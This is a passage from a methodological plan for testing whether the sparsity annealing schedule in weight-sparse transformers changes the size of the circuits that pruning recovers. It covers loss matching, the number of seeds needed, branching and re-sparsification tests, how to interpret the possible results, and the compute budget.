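The schedule may itself kill neurons, so adjusting statistically for the number of dead neurons could remove part of the schedule's effect. If an abrupt cut kills 20% of the neurons, training a gradually annealed model with 20% fewer neurons and the same number of nonzero weights would show whether losing neurons is enough to explain the difference in circuits. All arms should also omit the rule that keeps at least four weights per neuron, since it could hide the schedule's effect on neuron death.

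The pruner's settings have varied even within one project. OpenAI's *Circuit Sparsity Visualizer and Models*, the guide to its released models, lists four sets of pruning runs that differ in the number of tuning iterations (256 or 768), the batch size (three values) and the version of the algorithm. A fair comparison needs the same pruning procedure for every model. The experimenter could tune the pruner on pilot models from every arm, choose 16 settings for each task, and then try all 16 on every model. Whoever does the pruning shouldn't know which schedule produced which model.

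### Three ways to match the loss

The arms will probably reach different losses, and matching those losses can introduce a new difference between the models. For example, *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) found that larger language models did better on downstream tasks than smaller ones with the same pretraining loss.

Suppose schedules A and B both produce circuits of 100 edges after 1 billion tokens, but A has a loss of 1.25 and B has a loss of 1.30. Suppose also that both schedules produced circuits of 85 edges after 500 million tokens, when A's loss was 1.30.

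| How the experimenter matches the loss | Edges with A | Edges with B | Smaller circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop A after 500 million tokens | 85 | 100 | A |
| Widen B, with the same number of nonzero weights | 100 | 88 | B |
| Give B more nonzero weights | 100 | 115 | A |

Stopping A early makes its circuits look 15% smaller than B's, but B's circuits were just as small at that point in training. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of the schedule with the tendency of circuits to grow as training continues. A checkpoint from the middle of a run is also taken while the learning rate is high and the mask may still be changing. Running a complete, shorter schedule for A would fix this second problem, but A and B would still differ in training length.

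Gao and colleagues found that a larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has both a lower loss and smaller circuits, so widening B favors it. Raising B's density also lowers its loss, but tends to enlarge its circuits. If an experimenter used only one of these methods, that choice could determine which schedule appeared to produce smaller circuits.

Fitting a curve for each arm shows this dependence. The experimenter trains every arm at densities of 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.4%, keeps width and tokens fixed, and plots circuit size against loss. The main result is the gap between two curves at the same loss. In the example, A would still do better, because B needs more weights to reach a loss of 1.25. That would be a good reason to use A, but it wouldn't show that the dense phase had a lasting effect on its circuits, since any improvement in optimization might have produced the same result.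 The tests of path dependence address that question.

### A difference that disappears or reverses

Suppose that doubling the density lowers the loss by 0.04 and enlarges circuits by 41%, or half a unit in log2, under every schedule. If S is a model's circuit size, L its loss and L* the common loss, its matched size is

log2 S* = log2 S + 12.5 (L − L*)

The factor 12.5 is 0.5 divided by 0.04. With a common loss of 1.30, three schedules might compare like this:

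| Schedule | Loss at 0.2% density | Edges at 0.2% density | Edges at a loss of 1.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear ramp | 1.30 | 80 | 80 |
| Cut after 25% of training | 1.32 | 67 | 80 |
| Sparse from the start | 1.34 | 64 | 91 |

At the same density, the abrupt cut and sparse-from-start training both produce smaller circuits than the linear ramp. After matching, the abrupt cut's circuits are no longer smaller, and the sparse-from-start circuits are 13% larger than the ramp's.

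The result is sensitive to the slope, though. If doubling the density enlarged circuits by only 20%, the sparse-from-start circuits would have 77 edges at a loss of 1.30, still slightly fewer than the ramp's. Each arm therefore needs its own measured slope, and the common loss should lie within the range that every arm reached. With a factor of 12.5, even an uncorrected loss difference of 0.01 shifts the comparison of circuit sizes by about 9%.

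### How many seeds?

Working in log2 turns ratios into differences, so a twofold difference in circuit size is 1 and a 1.25-fold difference is about 0.32. For a test at the 5% level with 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size), the approximate number of runs per arm is

n = 2 (1.96 + 0.84)² σ² / δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation between seeds and δ is the difference to detect, both in log2 units. Since σ is unknown, the table includes two possible values. A σ of 0.3 would mean that a model one standard deviation above average has circuits 23% larger than average.

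| Difference in circuit size | Runs per arm if σ is 0.3 | Runs per arm if σ is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1-fold | 75 | 208 |
| 1.25-fold | 14 | 38 |
| 1.5-fold | 5 | 12 |
| Twofold | 2 | 4 |

The figure of two runs is misleading because the formula assumes that σ is known. Two runs per arm are too few to estimate σ, and a t-test using that estimate would detect the twofold difference only about 45% of the time. Five runs per arm is a more sensible minimum, even for large effects.

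*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends estimating the variation from a pilot of about ten seeds, but that estimate would still be quite uncertain. If ten runs gave an estimate of 0.3, the 95% confidence interval for the true value would run from about 0.21 to 0.55, and detecting a 1.25-fold difference could take anywhere from 7 to 46 runs. The experimenter should plan for the upper part of that range or decide in advance how to add runs.

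Giving each seed the same initial weights in every arm might help, because the test could then use the differences between paired runs. If paired runs had a correlation of 0.5, the required number of runs would fall by half. But different schedules may soon make the paired runs diverge, leaving a correlation close to zero.

Testing several pairs of schedules also raises the chance of a false positive. Correcting for four planned comparisons raises the number of runs needed to detect a 1.25-fold difference from 14 per arm to about 20. Uncertainty in the fitted curves would raise it further. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, warn that a test's real error rates can differ from its stated ones when the data don't fit its assumptions. A few seeds with unusually large circuits could cause that problem here, so the experimenter should publish every run's result, not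 just the averages.

### Branches from one dense checkpoint

A direct test of path dependence starts by training a dense model for 10% of a run and making nine copies. Three copies follow a linear density ramp, three a geometric ramp and three an abrupt cut. Copies with the same schedule train on the remaining text in different orders. All nine start with the same dense features, so consistent differences between the three groups must come from training after the split. Repeating the test from several independently trained dense models would show whether the differences depend on the starting model.

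The differences also need comparing with ordinary seed variation. Suppose circuit size typically differs by 10% between copies on the same schedule, by 15% between schedules and by 23% between independent seeds. With enough copies to rule out chance, a researcher could conclude that the schedule affects circuit size. But a researcher who wanted smaller circuits might gain more by training several seeds and keeping the one with the smallest circuits.

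Branches also start with the same neuron numbering, so an experimenter can compare their masks directly, whereas two independent models may have equivalent circuits in differently numbered neurons. To find out how much the sparse models inherit from dense training, one could branch at 0%, 1%, 10% and 25% of training and give every branch the same number of steps afterward. The branches at 0% share starting weights but no learning. If masks overlap more when the split comes later, the extra overlap comes from what the model learned while dense.

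### Making a sparse model dense again

The other test starts with two finished sparse models, one annealed gradually and one cut abruptly. The experimenter removes both masks, trains the models as dense networks for a while, and then makes two copies of each, one for each route back to 0.2% density. If gradual annealing normally gave 80-edge circuits and an abrupt cut gave 100-edge ones, the two extreme outcomes would be:

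| First route | Second route | Edges if only the first route matters | Edges if only the second matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual | Gradual | 80 | 80 |
| Gradual | Abrupt | 80 | 100 |
| Abrupt | Gradual | 100 | 80 |
| Abrupt | Abrupt | 100 | 100 |

If the first route affects the final circuits, that would be strong evidence of path dependence, because the effect would have survived a dense phase and a second sparsification. If only the second route matters, the schedule still affects the circuits, but researchers could undo the effect by sparsifying the model again. Varying the dense interval from 1% to 50% of the original training length would show how quickly any effect of the first route fades.

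Dead neurons could produce a false trace because they would stay dead after the mask is removed. The experimenter should therefore give them small random weights when the dense interval begins. The dense models should also reach similar losses before the second sparsification. Otherwise, one may simply have recovered less than the other.

### What would each result mean?

| Result | Interpretation |
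|---|---|
| Arms reach different losses, but all fall on the same curve of loss against circuit size | The schedule affects only the loss |
| Curves differ at equal loss, and the gap survives longer training at the target density | The schedule has a lasting effect on circuits |
| Curves differ, but longer training at the target closes the gap | The effect is temporary |
| Both losses and matched circuit sizes are nearly the same | The schedule has no effect large enough to matter at this scale |

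Before concluding that the schedule has a lasting effect, the experimenter should check that the gap appears at several target task losses and does not appear equally on a nonsense task. The case would be much stronger if the first route affected the results of the re-sparsification test.

A finding of no effect needs a narrow confidence interval, since a small experiment can easily miss a real difference. With 14 runs per arm and a standard deviation of 0.3, an estimate of zero would have a 95% interval of about ±0.23 in log2 units. That would rule out differences larger than about 18%, but not a 10% difference. The conclusion would apply only to circuit size, but the same models could be used to test disentanglement and legibility, for example with the automated descriptions of weights in *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*.

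### Is it affordable?

With GPT-2's usual proportions, the base model has about 250 million weights, counting the zeros. Training it on 1 billion tokens takes about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations, or roughly an hour on an Nvidia H100 GPU at 40% of its peak speed. Top-k masking would add to the time.

Trying five learning rates in each of 16 arms takes 80 runs. The main comparison could use five arms, each with 20 seeds at the target density and 5 at each of the two neighboring densities, for 150 runs. Another 100 runs would allow a modest version of the two path-dependence tests. The total is 330 runs, which would take fewer than 1,000 GPU-hours even if masking doubled the training time.

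Pruning could take much more compute. With the 256 attempts per task that Gao and colleagues used, 20 tasks and 150 models would require 768,000 pruning runs. Using 16 shared settings instead would reduce this to 48,000 runs, or 800 GPU-hours if each run takes a minute on one GPU. The experimenter would also have to write more tasks, because the replication on simple stories used only three.

The released models can't replace new training. OpenAI provides final checkpoints, training curves and three dense models, but its guide lists no intermediate checkpoints or models from the schedule tests, and has only "todo" where the exact training settings should be. According to the guide, the quote-closing circuit comes from an older model trained with a method that handled several L0 values at the same time. Comparing that model with the other released models wouldn't separate the effect of the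 schedule from the effects of other changes in training. The dense models could serve as starting points for a branching test that takes little compute, although they have already finished training.

Code is less of an obstacle, because both the replication and *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* have public code for training and pruning. The paper also shows that larger runs are practical. Each of its main supervised runs trained a 416-million-parameter model on 5 billion tokens, which took about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, eight times as many as training the base model here takes. Repeating the most important comparison at that size, with 20 seeds for each of two schedules, would take about 350 GPU-hours, not counting masking and pruning. The repeat would be worth doing even if the small models showed no effect, because a two-layer model has few ways to arrange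 a circuit and the schedule might matter more in a deeper one.
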